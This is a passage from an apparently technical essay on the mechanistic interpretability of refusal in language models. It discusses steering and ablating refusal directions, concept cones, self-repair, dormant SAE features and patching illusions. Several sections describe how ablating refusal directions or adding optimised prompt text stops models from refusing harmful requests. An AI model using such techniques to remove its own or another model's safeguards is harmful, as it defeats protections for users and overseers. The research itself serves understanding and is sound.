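Removing one effective safety direction and testing each category separately gives better evidence that the categories differ. In Gemma, this cut refusals from 100% to 15% or less for XSTest and all six safety categories. In the other four categories, between 34% and 45% of refusals remained, so these seem to depend partly on something other than that direction. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reports a similar imbalance in Llama 3.1 8B. The directions for correct and mistaken refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.41, and removing the direction for correct refusals reduced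 those refusals more than mistaken ones.

Two directions can have the same effect on refusal when added but different effects when removed, even if the model has a single refusal mechanism. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation h extends more than 5 units along a direction w. Let u be another direction, whose cosine with w is c. Adding αu moves the activation αc units along w, so any u with a positive c causes refusal if α is large enough. If c = 0.5, α must be twice as large for u as for w.

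The strength of an ablation can't be increased. If a harmful request puts the activation 10 units along w, its component along u is 10c. Removing that component reduces the extent along w by 10c × c, or 10c². With c = 0.5, the activation still extends 7.5 units along w and the model still refuses. Removing u takes away only a fraction c² of what the model uses, whereas adding u has an effect proportional to c, which extra strength can make up for.

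Redundancy can have the same result. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of an activation h = (y, y), which holds the same quantity twice. Removing the first coordinate leaves (0, y), which still contains y. If either copy is enough to trigger a behaviour, adding to either one will cause it, but removing just one won't stop it. Jiang removed single directions from small models trained to track simple quantities, such as the nesting depth of brackets, and in every case a newly trained classifier could recover the quantity as accurately as before. These experiments did not involve refusal, but the same kind of redundancy could explain some of the weak results from ablating refusal directions.

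In Llama, Joad and colleagues also took the directions for ablation from a different layer than the directions for steering, so part of the contrast may come from comparing different vectors.

### How much the directions share

A typical cosine of 0.5 sounds low, but a set of such vectors has a good deal in common. Take 11 unit vectors in which every pair has a cosine of 0.5, and let m be their average. For any one of them,

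u·m = (1 + 10 × 0.5) / 11 = 0.545

The squared length of m is the average of these products, so it is also 0.545. The cosine between u and m is 0.545/√0.545 = √0.545, or 0.74, so about 55% of each vector's squared length lies along m. If the 11 vectors were perpendicular to each other, the cosine would be only 0.30.

The same calculation with the published cosines for Gemma gives values between 0.57 and 0.96. The XSTest direction and the direction for incomplete requests are nearly perpendicular to each other, yet their cosines with the average of the other nine directions are 0.53 and 0.56. As in the earlier three-dimensional example, the components perpendicular to that average point in partly opposite directions, which cancels the overlap.

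However, the later layers may respond to something other than the average. The XSTest direction makes Gemma refuse half of the harmless prompts at only about a third of the strength that the direction for incomplete requests needs. If the later layers responded to the average, the XSTest direction should need the most strength, because it has the lowest cosine with the average.

Some of the overlap could also come from how Joad and colleagues built the directions. Ten of them start from the average activation of the same pool of harmless prompts. If this average and the averages for two refusal categories are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions from the harmless average meet at 60 degrees, a cosine of 0.5. Prompts on any two unrelated topics would give the same result if their averages were spaced the same way. The shared component may therefore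 partly reflect what is unusual about the harmless pool. The XSTest direction, which has its own harmless prompts, has the lowest average cosine with the others, at 0.38, compared with an average of 0.59 among the other ten. Computing directions for ordinary topics from the same pool would show how much of the overlap is specific to refusal.

### A shared core of features

To explain the overlap, Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features, called latents. In each category, they ranked the latents by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Steering Gemma with an average of the top ten latents' directions gave refusal rates of 71% to 100% on harmful prompts and 65% to 100% on harmless ones, while randomly chosen latents had much weaker effects.

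They then compared the top 1,000 latents in each category. At the middle of the three layers they examined, 893 of the SAE's 16,384 latents were on all 11 lists. They describe these as a reusable core and the remaining latents as specific to certain styles or subjects. On this account, the core determines whether the model refuses, and the other latents influence what it says.

That core is probably smaller than reported. Khindkar and Povarova, using the same kind of SAE at the same layer, report about 91 active latents per token, so a list of 1,000 must include many that barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. Latents that are never active on either set of prompts all tie at zero. If enough of them made the lists, breaking ties in a fixed order would put the same ones on every list.

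Vectors can also share latents and still point in different directions. If two perpendicular latents have weights of 0.97 and 0.26 in one vector and 0.26 and 0.97 in another, the vectors contain the same latents but have a cosine of only 0.5. The 11 directions could share a core set of latents and differ in this way, but the overlap counts ignore the weights, so they can't show whether this is the case.

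The results for Llama fit the account less well. With the SAE-based direction for help with crimes, Llama refused 98% of harmless prompts but only 59% of harmful ones. With the direction for hate speech, it refused 96% of harmless prompts and 86% of harmful ones. If both directions acted on a single control, their refusal rates on harmful prompts would be similar when their rates on harmless prompts were about equal. A more direct test would steer with only the core latents, and then with only the category-specific ones, at strengths well below the ceiling. If the account is right, the core latents should change how often the model refuses, while the category-specific ones should mainly change the reasons it gives.

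## Separate mechanisms that produce the same behaviour

Two interventions can produce equal refusal rates without acting through a shared mechanism. A model could have two mechanisms for the same behaviour, built from different components and converging only at the output, and each intervention could act through a different one.

Suppose a model refuses if either of two coordinates of its activation, h₁ or h₂, exceeds 5, and that separate components read the two coordinates. Adding a long enough vector along either coordinate causes refusals, even though the two vectors are perpendicular and nothing before the final decision responds to both.

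Biologists call it degeneracy when different parts do the same job. *Multistability and metastability* summarises evidence from Edelman and Gally (2001) that degeneracy occurs at levels from the genetic code to social communication. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* contrasts it with engineering redundancy, which repeats identical parts. A boat with sails and oars is degenerate in this sense, unlike one with two identical engines. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* gives an example from Eve Marder's work, in which two simulated versions of a small rhythm-producing circuit of neurons fired in the same pattern despite having completely different ion channels and synapses.

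The three refusal vectors of Cheng and colleagues are not a good example of separate mechanisms producing the same behaviour, because most of each vector's effect remained when it could pass only through another vector's circuit. Other refusal directions might be better examples.

### Perpendicular directions can affect each other

It is tempting to treat perpendicular directions as separate mechanisms. If r and v are perpendicular and have length 1, removing v from an activation h leaves its extent along r unchanged:

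r·(h − (h·v)v) = r·h − (h·v)(r·v) = r·h

But this holds only at the layer where the removal takes place. If h = (4, 1) and the next layer adds twice the first coordinate to the second, the result is (4, 9). If we remove the first coordinate before that layer, the result is (0, 1). The second coordinate of the result falls from 9 to 1, although the removal changed only the first coordinate of h.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found this effect in real models. They trained a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. They then removed one direction while the model processed 128 harmful instructions, and tracked the cosine between the other direction and the activation at the prompt's last token. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

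Nearly perpendicular directions can also have almost no influence on each other. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that steering one personality trait had a large effect on that trait and a negligible effect on traits with nearly perpendicular vectors. An intervention is therefore needed to find out whether two such directions influence each other, because the angle alone doesn't show it.

### Cones of refusal directions

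Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent to find directions that would make refusals more likely the more strongly they were added, and whose removal would stop refusals of harmful requests without changing the answers to harmless ones. They generated the target texts for this training by intervening on the same model with the difference-in-means direction.

The trained directions affected refusal about as much as the difference-in-means directions did, but had different side effects. In seven models, removing the difference-in-means direction lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by an average of 5.6 points, compared with 3.1 for the trained direction.

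The next question was whether whole regions of activation space have the same effect. Wollschläger and colleagues trained sets of perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_N so that every combination

λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with all λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

would also work as a refusal direction. They call such a region a concept cone. The coefficients can't be negative because −bᵢ would push away from refusal. In every model they tested, they found cones with up to five dimensions, and they checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. The least effective samples became worse as they added dimensions, and this happened faster in small Qwen 2.5 models than in large ones.

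A five-dimensional cone contains infinitely many directions, but most are fairly similar to each other. Two directions sampled at random with Wollschläger and colleagues' method have an average cosine similarity of 0.70. Only directions near different edges of the cone are close to perpendicular.

A single mechanism can also produce a cone. Suppose refusal depends on only one direction, w, an equal mixture of five basis vectors. Each basis vector then has a cosine of 1/√5, or 0.45, with w, and every other direction in the cone has a higher cosine. Adding any direction in the cone therefore causes refusals at a sufficient strength.

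A single direction explains the effects of removal less easily. Removing bᵢ reduces the activation's component along w by (h·bᵢ)(bᵢ·w). The five reductions add up to h·w, so each is a fifth of the total on average. A single direction could therefore explain the results only if losing about a fifth were enough to prevent a refusal, or if the loss grew in later layers. Such growth is plausible, because removing one direction had already weakened another perpendicular to it. The cones alone don't show how many mechanisms there are, and Wollschläger and colleagues left the question open, saying it needed a stricter test.

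### The definition of representational independence

Their test is called representational independence. Two directions λ and μ have this property over a set of layers L if, for every layer l in L,

cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, λ) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾ without μ, λ)

cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, μ) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾ without λ, μ)

Here x⁽ˡ⁾ is the normal activation at layer l, and "without μ" means the activation at that layer when the researchers remove μ there and at every earlier layer. In other words, removing one direction must not change how strongly the activations express the other at any layer in the set. Unlike perpendicularity, this condition accounts for what the layers compute in between.

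Exact equality is almost impossible. Even if the perpendicular directions λ and μ never interact, removing μ shortens the activation, which raises its cosine with λ by a factor of 1/√(1 − c²), where c is the cosine between the activation and μ. For c = 0.2, the increase is 2%. Wollschläger and colleagues made the differences between the two sides small by adding their squares to the training objective.

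This search found a refusal direction that was nearly independent of the difference-in-means direction. In Gemma 2 2B, removing either direction barely changed the other. Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for more directions, requiring each to be independent of the difference-in-means direction and of those already found. The new directions were more effective than random vectors, but later ones were less effective than earlier ones.

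They suggest that the decline may occur because each new direction has to satisfy more constraints, which makes the optimisation harder, or because the model has only a few directions that contribute independently to refusal. One could distinguish these explanations by requiring each new direction to be independent of an equal number of random directions instead, which would add constraints without using up real refusal directions.

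Removing more of the independent directions from Gemma 2 2B at once reduced refusals further, although the effect eventually levelled off. Removing more difference-in-means directions, taken from different layers, did not reduce refusals further. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal and that several distinct mechanisms produce it.

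### Independent directions may still feed one mechanism

The definition compares only how strongly activations express each direction, not what later layers do with them. Suppose a model refuses when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 5. Removing h₁ does not change h₂, so apart from the small change in length, the two directions are representationally independent. But the model has a single mechanism, which adds h₁ and h₂.

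*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) draws a similar distinction in response to the concept cones. It describes a model as first detecting concepts and then routing them to a behaviour. Several detectors can share a route or have separate ones, so the independent directions could be separate detectors that share a route to refusal.

The results of removing several directions together don't rule this out. Suppose that later layers read one direction w, that the activation lies mostly along it, and that the perpendicular directions found by the search have cosines c₁, c₂, … with w. Removing the first k of them takes away a fraction

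c₁² + c₂² + … + c_k²

of the activation's extent along w. This sum increases with k but can't exceed 1. If the search finds the best directions first, later ones have less effect by themselves and add less to the total. A single direction would therefore produce the same pattern of declining individual effects and diminishing joint gains. Tracing the circuits of the independent directions and swapping them, as Cheng and colleagues did with their vectors, would be more informative.

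The definition also uses one fixed direction at every layer, but models may represent the same concept along different directions at different layers. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) measured this for directions related to risk-taking. The absolute cosine between versions of the same direction was about 0.5 when they were two layers apart, and close to that of random directions when they were eight layers apart. One type of direction was more stable, with a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 even across 14 to 16 layers. If refusal directions also rotate, removing μ could weaken the later version of λ without changing the original λ, and the pair would still pass the test.

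### Does the model use the trained directions?

As with the code vectors, optimisation may have found directions that play no part in the model's normal behaviour. The ablation results are evidence against the simplest version of this objection. Removing a direction has an effect only if the activation has a component along it, so these directions can't be entirely absent from normal activations.

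But the activation h might have about the same component along the direction r on every prompt. If h·r is always about 10, removing r is equivalent to adding −10r on every prompt, which is ordinary steering with a fixed vector. The search could then have found a vector that suppresses refusals through an abnormal mechanism. Training the direction to leave answers to harmless requests unchanged doesn't rule this out, because steering away from refusal may have little effect on answers that weren't refusals. It would help to know whether h·r differs between requests the model refuses and those it answers.

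Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether text can influence their first independent direction. They optimised additions to harmful prompts to make the activations express the direction less and to obtain a compliant answer. The additions did reduce the direction's expression, and the model complied with 36% of the prompts, about as often as when the researchers removed the direction. However, the compliance could have come from other changes that the text caused. The experiment also doesn't show that normal refusals depend on the direction.

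They also acknowledge the limitation that they trained all the directions on the same target texts. This may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. It also makes the similar behaviour a result of the training and not an independent discovery about the model.

Directions computed from averages avoid some of these problems because they start from activations that the model itself produces. When Joad and colleagues removed such a direction, some refusals in other categories remained, although a single mechanism could also explain this result.

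*Minionese* (2026), a later study of refusal across languages, fitted cones of up to five dimensions directly to stored activations and correlated the basis directions' margins across languages. A low correlation meant that two directions did well in different languages. Four of the five directions had correlations between −0.2 and 0.2 with each other. One direction had negative margins for Japanese and Korean in one model, and another separated Arabic from the other languages in a second model. *Minionese* nevertheless concludes that refusal across languages is effectively one-dimensional. Unlike the measure used by Wollschläger and colleagues, its measure doesn't test what happens to one direction when another is removed.

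The number of refusal directions may also depend on the wording of the training data. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, considers the gradient that training sends to the last layer's activation when a refusal begins with token t:

g = Wp − w_t

Here w_t is the output vector for that token and Wp is the average output vector under the model's current predictions. Gradient descent favours changes opposite to g, and so towards w_t. If every refusal in the data begins with the same word, all the examples share the w_t term of the gradient.

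Labunets measures how concentrated such a set of vectors is with the stable rank, the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. For a list of opening tokens, it equals 1/f, where f is the share of the most common opening. A single opening gives a stable rank of 1, and four equally common openings give 4. In a small OLMo 2 model, when the openings were more varied, the gradients and the resulting activation changes had a higher stable rank, and ablating the difference-in-means direction had a weaker effect. A model could therefore acquire several refusal directions because it has learned several ways to begin a refusal, even if a single mechanism determines when it refuses.

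### Two ways of specifying the same task

Prompts provide a better case for separate mechanisms because they leave the model's computation intact. One can get a model to name the capital of Egypt by giving it example pairs, such as Japan and Tokyo, or by telling it to map countries to their capitals. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) asked in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* whether the model represents the task the same way in both cases.

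They used function vectors, which Todd and colleagues had introduced in 2024 for prompts with examples. The method works as follows:

1. For prompts that the model answers correctly, average each attention head's output at the final token.
2. Make uninformative prompts by shuffling the answers in the examples, so that Japan might go with Paris.
3. On these prompts, replace one head's output at a time with its average from step 1, and measure the increase in the probability of the correct answer.
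4. Take the 20 heads with the largest increases and add up their averages to get the function vector.

To extend this to instructions, Davidson and colleagues had a large model write many instructions for each of 50 tasks and kept the five that worked best. Instead of shuffled examples, they used three kinds of uninformative text: random token sequences about as probable as the instructions, passages from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks. In the best models, adding the instruction vector raised accuracy on bare questions from below 20% to above 50%.

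The instruction vectors and the example vectors came from mostly different attention heads. They shared 7 of their top 20 heads in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, and 4 of 20 in both versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The 3B model has 672 heads and the 8B model has 1,024, so two random sets of 20 would share an average of 0.6 and 0.4 heads, respectively. The overlap is small but at least ten times what chance would give, which suggests two partly overlapping mechanisms.

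Noise could also reduce the overlap, particularly because the instruction heads had smaller and more spread-out effects. But Davidson and colleagues found that the top instruction heads varied little with instruction length or the type of uninformative text, so noise of that kind is unlikely to account for most of the difference.

They also built mixed vectors, using the heads found with one kind of prompt and those heads' average outputs on the other. All the mixtures did worse than the ordinary vectors. Accuracy usually fell less when they combined instruction heads with outputs from examples than when they combined example heads with outputs from instructions. Vectors built from heads unconnected to either kind of prompt did not improve accuracy over using no vector. The instruction heads thus seem to play a minor part when the model works from examples, while the example heads seem less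 useful for instructions.

Adding both vectors at the same layer usually gave higher accuracy than adding either one alone. The exception was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where the layer was a poor choice for the instruction vector. Davidson and colleagues take the gain as evidence that the vectors carry different information. But in some models and tests, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so a stronger intervention could explain the gain there.

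Even if adding both vectors works better than doubling one of them, that would not prove that there are two representations. Both vectors could be noisy estimates of one task direction s, with independent errors e₁ and e₂ of similar size. Their sum is then 2s + e₁ + e₂, in which the useful part has doubled but the error has grown only by a factor of about √2. Doubling one vector would double its error too, so the sum could work better.

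The difference between the two sets of heads is stronger evidence of separate mechanisms than the gain from combining the vectors. The averages come from prompts that the model answered correctly without any intervention, so both sets of heads contribute information present in normal processing. The objection that optimisation has found directions the model does not normally use therefore does not apply.

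The two mechanisms may still converge before the output. The shared heads tend to be in later layers, and their outputs for examples and instructions are more similar there. Davidson and colleagues note that they can't rule out a common task representation that their method fails to detect. Their result applies to the heads that supply the task information, so the components that use that information could be the same.

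### Compensation after a removal

A backup that is normally inactive can hide the effect of an ablation, just as a duplicate copy can. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an output y = x + f, where x normally equals an input value u. The backup f is 0 when x = u and equals u otherwise, so x normally produces the entire output. But if we ablate x by setting it to 0, f becomes u and y is still u, which would suggest that x contributes nothing.

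McGrath and colleagues found partial compensation of this kind in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a person plays. They measured each attention layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how the direct contributions of later layers changed.

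When a middle layer was ablated, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, a layer that directly contributes 2 logits would appear to contribute only 0.6 when ablated. Part of the compensation came from a later attention layer that increased its contribution, which McGrath and colleagues named the hydra effect. The rest came from late MLPs that normally reduce the logit of the top answer and did so less after the ablation.

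Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to individual attention heads, several families of models and general text. They define self-repair as

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct contribution)

If removing a head takes away a direct contribution of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. In experiments, self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the later layers overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

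Some self-repair needs no second mechanism and comes only from the rescaling of the final activation, which the model divides by a factor S proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the activation smaller, so the model scales up everything that remains. If S′ is the new factor, D is the change in the head's direct contribution, and nothing else changes, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × D

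If the logit is 15, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and D = −0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale therefore offsets more than half of the head's contribution. By one measure, this rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution, though Rushing and Nanda advise against treating that measure as precise.

Compensation can also come from components that normally counteract the one removed. If an early component adds x to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7x in response, removing the early component also removes the subtraction. The logit falls by only 0.3x, even though no other component has taken over the early one's function. Rushing and Nanda traced part of this effect to small sets of MLP neurons, which differed from prompt to prompt.

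Such opposition is common even without an ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, adjacent layers' contributions tend to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes wrote a vector in a similar direction to the missing contribution, mostly in early layers.

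This correction affects some directions much more than others. Many of the strongest components of a layer's contribution had an eigenvalue near −1 in the next layer's symmetrised Jacobian, and others had one near 0.5. Adding a small vector v with eigenvalue λ leaves roughly (1 + λ)v after the next layer. A vector with an eigenvalue near −1 would therefore almost disappear, while one with an eigenvalue near 0.5 would grow by about half. Interventions along two directions could need very different strengths to have the same effect, even if the directions belong to equally important mechanisms.

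Compensation also means that several arrangements of two components, A and B, can give the same ablation results.

| Arrangement | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A produces refusals | Answers | Refuses | Answers |
| A and B are both active, and either is enough | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |
| A is active, and B takes over if A is missing | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |
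| The model needs both A and B | Answers | Answers | Answers |

In the middle two rows, removing A alone would wrongly suggest that the model doesn't use it. Removing both A and B reveals the mistake but doesn't distinguish the two rows. We need to know whether B is active in a normal run to tell them apart.

A search for representationally independent directions is likely to miss the arrangement in the third row. If removing A makes the model express B more strongly, A and B don't meet the definition of representational independence, even though they are separate mechanisms in the sense that matters here.

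### Dormant refusal features

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) looked for backup components of this kind in refusal. They used SAEs to find latents that could be ablated together to stop Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.1 8B from refusing harmful prompts. In Llama, 77 of the 110 latents were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter, as were 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma.

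When Prakash and colleagues left the inactive latents out of the ablation, it stopped refusals on 372 prompts in Llama instead of about 600, and on 103 in Gemma instead of about 280. Removing an inactive latent should make no difference, so they infer that removing the active latents switches on some of the dormant ones, which then help to preserve the refusal. Removing equal numbers of random active latents stopped no refusals in Llama and five in Gemma, so general damage is unlikely to explain the main effect.

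The recordings confirm that dormant latents switch on, but it is less clear that they form a backup mechanism for refusal. In Llama, 74% of the dormant latents became active on the fixed tokens around the user's request after the ablation, and about 97% of those did so on the marker that begins the text. These models process each token using only that token and earlier ones, so the activation at the first token is normally the same for every prompt. Latents that switch on there must therefore be responding to the ablation, not detecting harmful content in the request. They could still influence the refusal, since later tokens can attend to the first one.

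In Gemma, the dormant latents were active across a wider range of tokens, and only 16% of their activity fell on the first token. This makes it more plausible that they are a genuine backup. Prakash and colleagues also forced these latents to be active on the first token while the models answered harmless requests. Gemma began to describe meditation as harmful and, at higher values, refused to discuss it. Llama produced fragments containing the word "no" but did not clearly refuse. The evidence for dormant refusal features is therefore stronger in Gemma, although the exact counts depend on the SAE. Prakash and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained from different random seeds shared only about 30% of their latents.

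## Vectors that work by routes the model does not normally use

Activating Gemma's dormant latents made it describe meditation as harmful, but that doesn't show that these latents produce its ordinary refusals. A vector can cause a behaviour that the model normally produces through a different mechanism. A direction can also track a behaviour closely without causing it. In either case, it would be a mistake to call the direction the model's representation of the behaviour.

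### The subspace-patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how activation patching can create such a vector, even though it only copies values from natural runs. To patch along a direction v of length 1, researchers run the model on prompts A and B and replace B's component along v with A's:

h_B ← h_B + (h_A·v − h_B·v)v

Replacing one activation's component along v with another's changes the output only if the two activations differ along v and the output responds to changes along v. Both conditions hold if the model uses v to produce the behaviour. But they can also hold if v is the sum of two unrelated directions, one along which the activations differ and one along which changes affect the output.

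Suppose activations have two coordinates. The first varies between prompts but does not affect the output. The second strongly affects the output but is zero on every natural prompt. Let h_A = (4, 0), h_B = (−4, 0) and v = (1, 1)/√2.

1. The component along v is 2.83 for h_A and −2.83 for h_B, a difference of 5.66.
2. Multiplying this difference by v gives (4, 4).
3. Adding that to h_B gives (0, 4).

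The second coordinate is now 4, so the output changes, although no natural prompt would have moved that coordinate from zero. Patching only the first coordinate gives (4, 0), which doesn't change the output, and patching only the second replaces 0 with 0. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant.

Although the disconnected direction lies in the null space, it determines how far the patch pushes the activation along the dormant direction. Ordinary steering doesn't need a disconnected direction, because adding αv moves the activation whether or not prompts differ along v. A vector that points entirely along a dormant direction would therefore work.

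Makelov and colleagues found a real case of this in GPT-2 Small. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, and should predict "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2023) had found that attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name and that the layer-8 MLP contributes little. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction inside that MLP and another in the residual stream, so that patching along either would make the model act as if the names were in the opposite order.

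| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Predictions changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without the part that three key heads can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual-stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

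The logit difference here is between the right and wrong names. Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction eliminates most of its effect, as the two-coordinate example predicts. Patching the whole MLP activation doesn't restore the effect, because it copies the dormant coordinate from the other prompt along with everything else. The residual-stream direction passes both tests.

Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction in the activations of an MLP with random weights. Adding the resulting change to the real MLP's output reduced the logit difference even more than the original direction had. The random MLP had learned nothing about names, so the effect must depend on where the layer is, between the heads that send the position signal and those that receive it.

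Weight edits can work in a similar way. ROME changes a stored fact by making a rank-1 change to an MLP's weights. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found that ROME's edits closely resembled interventions on a single direction, and that these interventions depended heavily on a disconnected part of the direction. This could explain why ROME succeeds even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

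### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the word "illusion". Several of them had developed the method that Makelov and colleagues used to train the directions. Wu and colleagues argued that natural activations usually vary in the null space as well as outside it, so a good direction can have a large disconnected part.

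Wu and colleagues' main example is a small network that Makelov and colleagues had used. For an input x, it computes h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Everyone agrees that the third coordinate carries the signal. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patched from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the remainder, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct direction.

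This result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1 before patching, and the output is then 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would increase the discrepancy, but it removes it. More generally, suppose two activations differ by kv, and v_r is the part of v outside the null space. Patching along v adds kv, and patching along the rescaled v_r adds kv_r. These differ only in the null space, so they have the same effect. Therefore, if the activations differ along a direction, a large disconnected part doesn't make that direction fail the test.

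The small network can't show that the test works, though, because its output depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1), and the remainder of any direction points that way after rescaling. The illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, therefore passes too. GPT-2's MLP writes to 768 dimensions, so its results don't have this problem.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because patching the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of predictions. They point out that the logit difference can halve while the probability of the right name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the average logit difference in this task was about 3.3, so a 46.7% reduction lowers the odds of the right name from roughly 27 to 1 to 6 to 1. This is a substantial effect for one component, even if it rarely changes the prediction. Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of the experiments on stored facts. Makelov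 and colleagues trained each of those directions on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the directions might not work for any other facts.

The remaining disagreement is about how to describe the MLP. In the two-coordinate example, (4, 0) is the sum of (2, 2) and (2, −2). One could say that the model uses two directions whose effects on the second coordinate cancel, and the patch changes only one. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely that many MLPs contain pairs that cancel so exactly. The experiment with random weights supports them. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported example of such a pair as a discovery about the network's latent causal structure. But even on their view, a successful patch doesn't show that the direction contributes to the output without an intervention.

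Makelov and colleagues recommend working in the residual stream, where they found no direction that is disconnected from all later components. Most steering vectors already act there, so they are less likely to have an exactly disconnected part, but a direction in the residual stream can still be dormant.

### A difference in means can activate a silent unit

A vector computed without training can also work by an unusual route. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a difference in means. It uses a small network with three units, each of which outputs zero or a positive number. The network assigns an activation to class A if the sum of these outputs is positive. Class A has two natural activations, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference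 in means is v = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) + v | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) + v | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Adding v moves both class-B activations into class A. For (0, 0, 1, 0), it works through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural activation. For (0, 0, 1, 1), it works through unit 1, which the network also uses for one of the natural class-A activations. Whether a vector works by a normal route can therefore depend on the prompt.

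To confirm that unit 3 was responsible, Grant and colleagues moved the steered activation to the nearest weighted average of natural class-A activations, and the network no longer assigned it to class A. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the correction also removes the effect that used the normal route. For both steered activations, the nearest such average is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units output zero. The correction fails because a point halfway between two natural activations is not necessarily natural.

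### Curved and straight paths

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found the same problem in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer-28 activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve, or manifold, through the averages. The curve for weekdays is a loop, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday.

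They then moved the activation from one answer's average to another's in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, probability passed from each answer to the next. On the straight line, it jumped between answers that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single answer. To see why, suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of a straight line between two days three steps apart is only 0.22 from the centre, far from the activation for any day.

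Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a curve to the model's normal output probabilities and measured how far the steered outputs strayed from it. The total deviation was 2.6 to 3.0 times as large when steering followed straight lines as when it followed curved paths. Across the four tasks, distances along the output curve had correlations of 0.89 to 0.999 with distances along the curve fitted to the activations, but only 0.36 to 0.89 with straight-line distances between activations.

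They also worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow their natural curve. The resulting paths resembled the activation curve more than straight lines did, with R² values of 0.47 to 0.78 compared with 0.23 to 0.42. But they searched only the 32 dimensions in which natural activations vary most. The search could not have found a path through directions in which they hardly vary, so it doesn't rule out a counterpart to the orthogonal code vectors.

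The curved and straight paths start and end at the same places, so these results don't show that straight-line steering fails to reach its target. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the activation with a point on the path instead of adding a vector to it, and they did not test refusal or other abstract behaviours, which may not have such a simple geometry.

Still, curvature is a reason to be more suspicious of long steering vectors than of short ones. If an activation lies on a circle of radius r and we move it a distance α along the tangent, it lands √(r² + α²) − r from the circle. For α = 0.2r this is 2% of r, and for α = 2r it is 124%. A short vector can therefore keep an activation close to the natural ones while a longer vector in the same direction moves it away from them. The orthogonal code vectors needed to be about three times as long as the original, so they are more likely to have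 moved activations away from the natural ones.

### Comparing steered and natural activations

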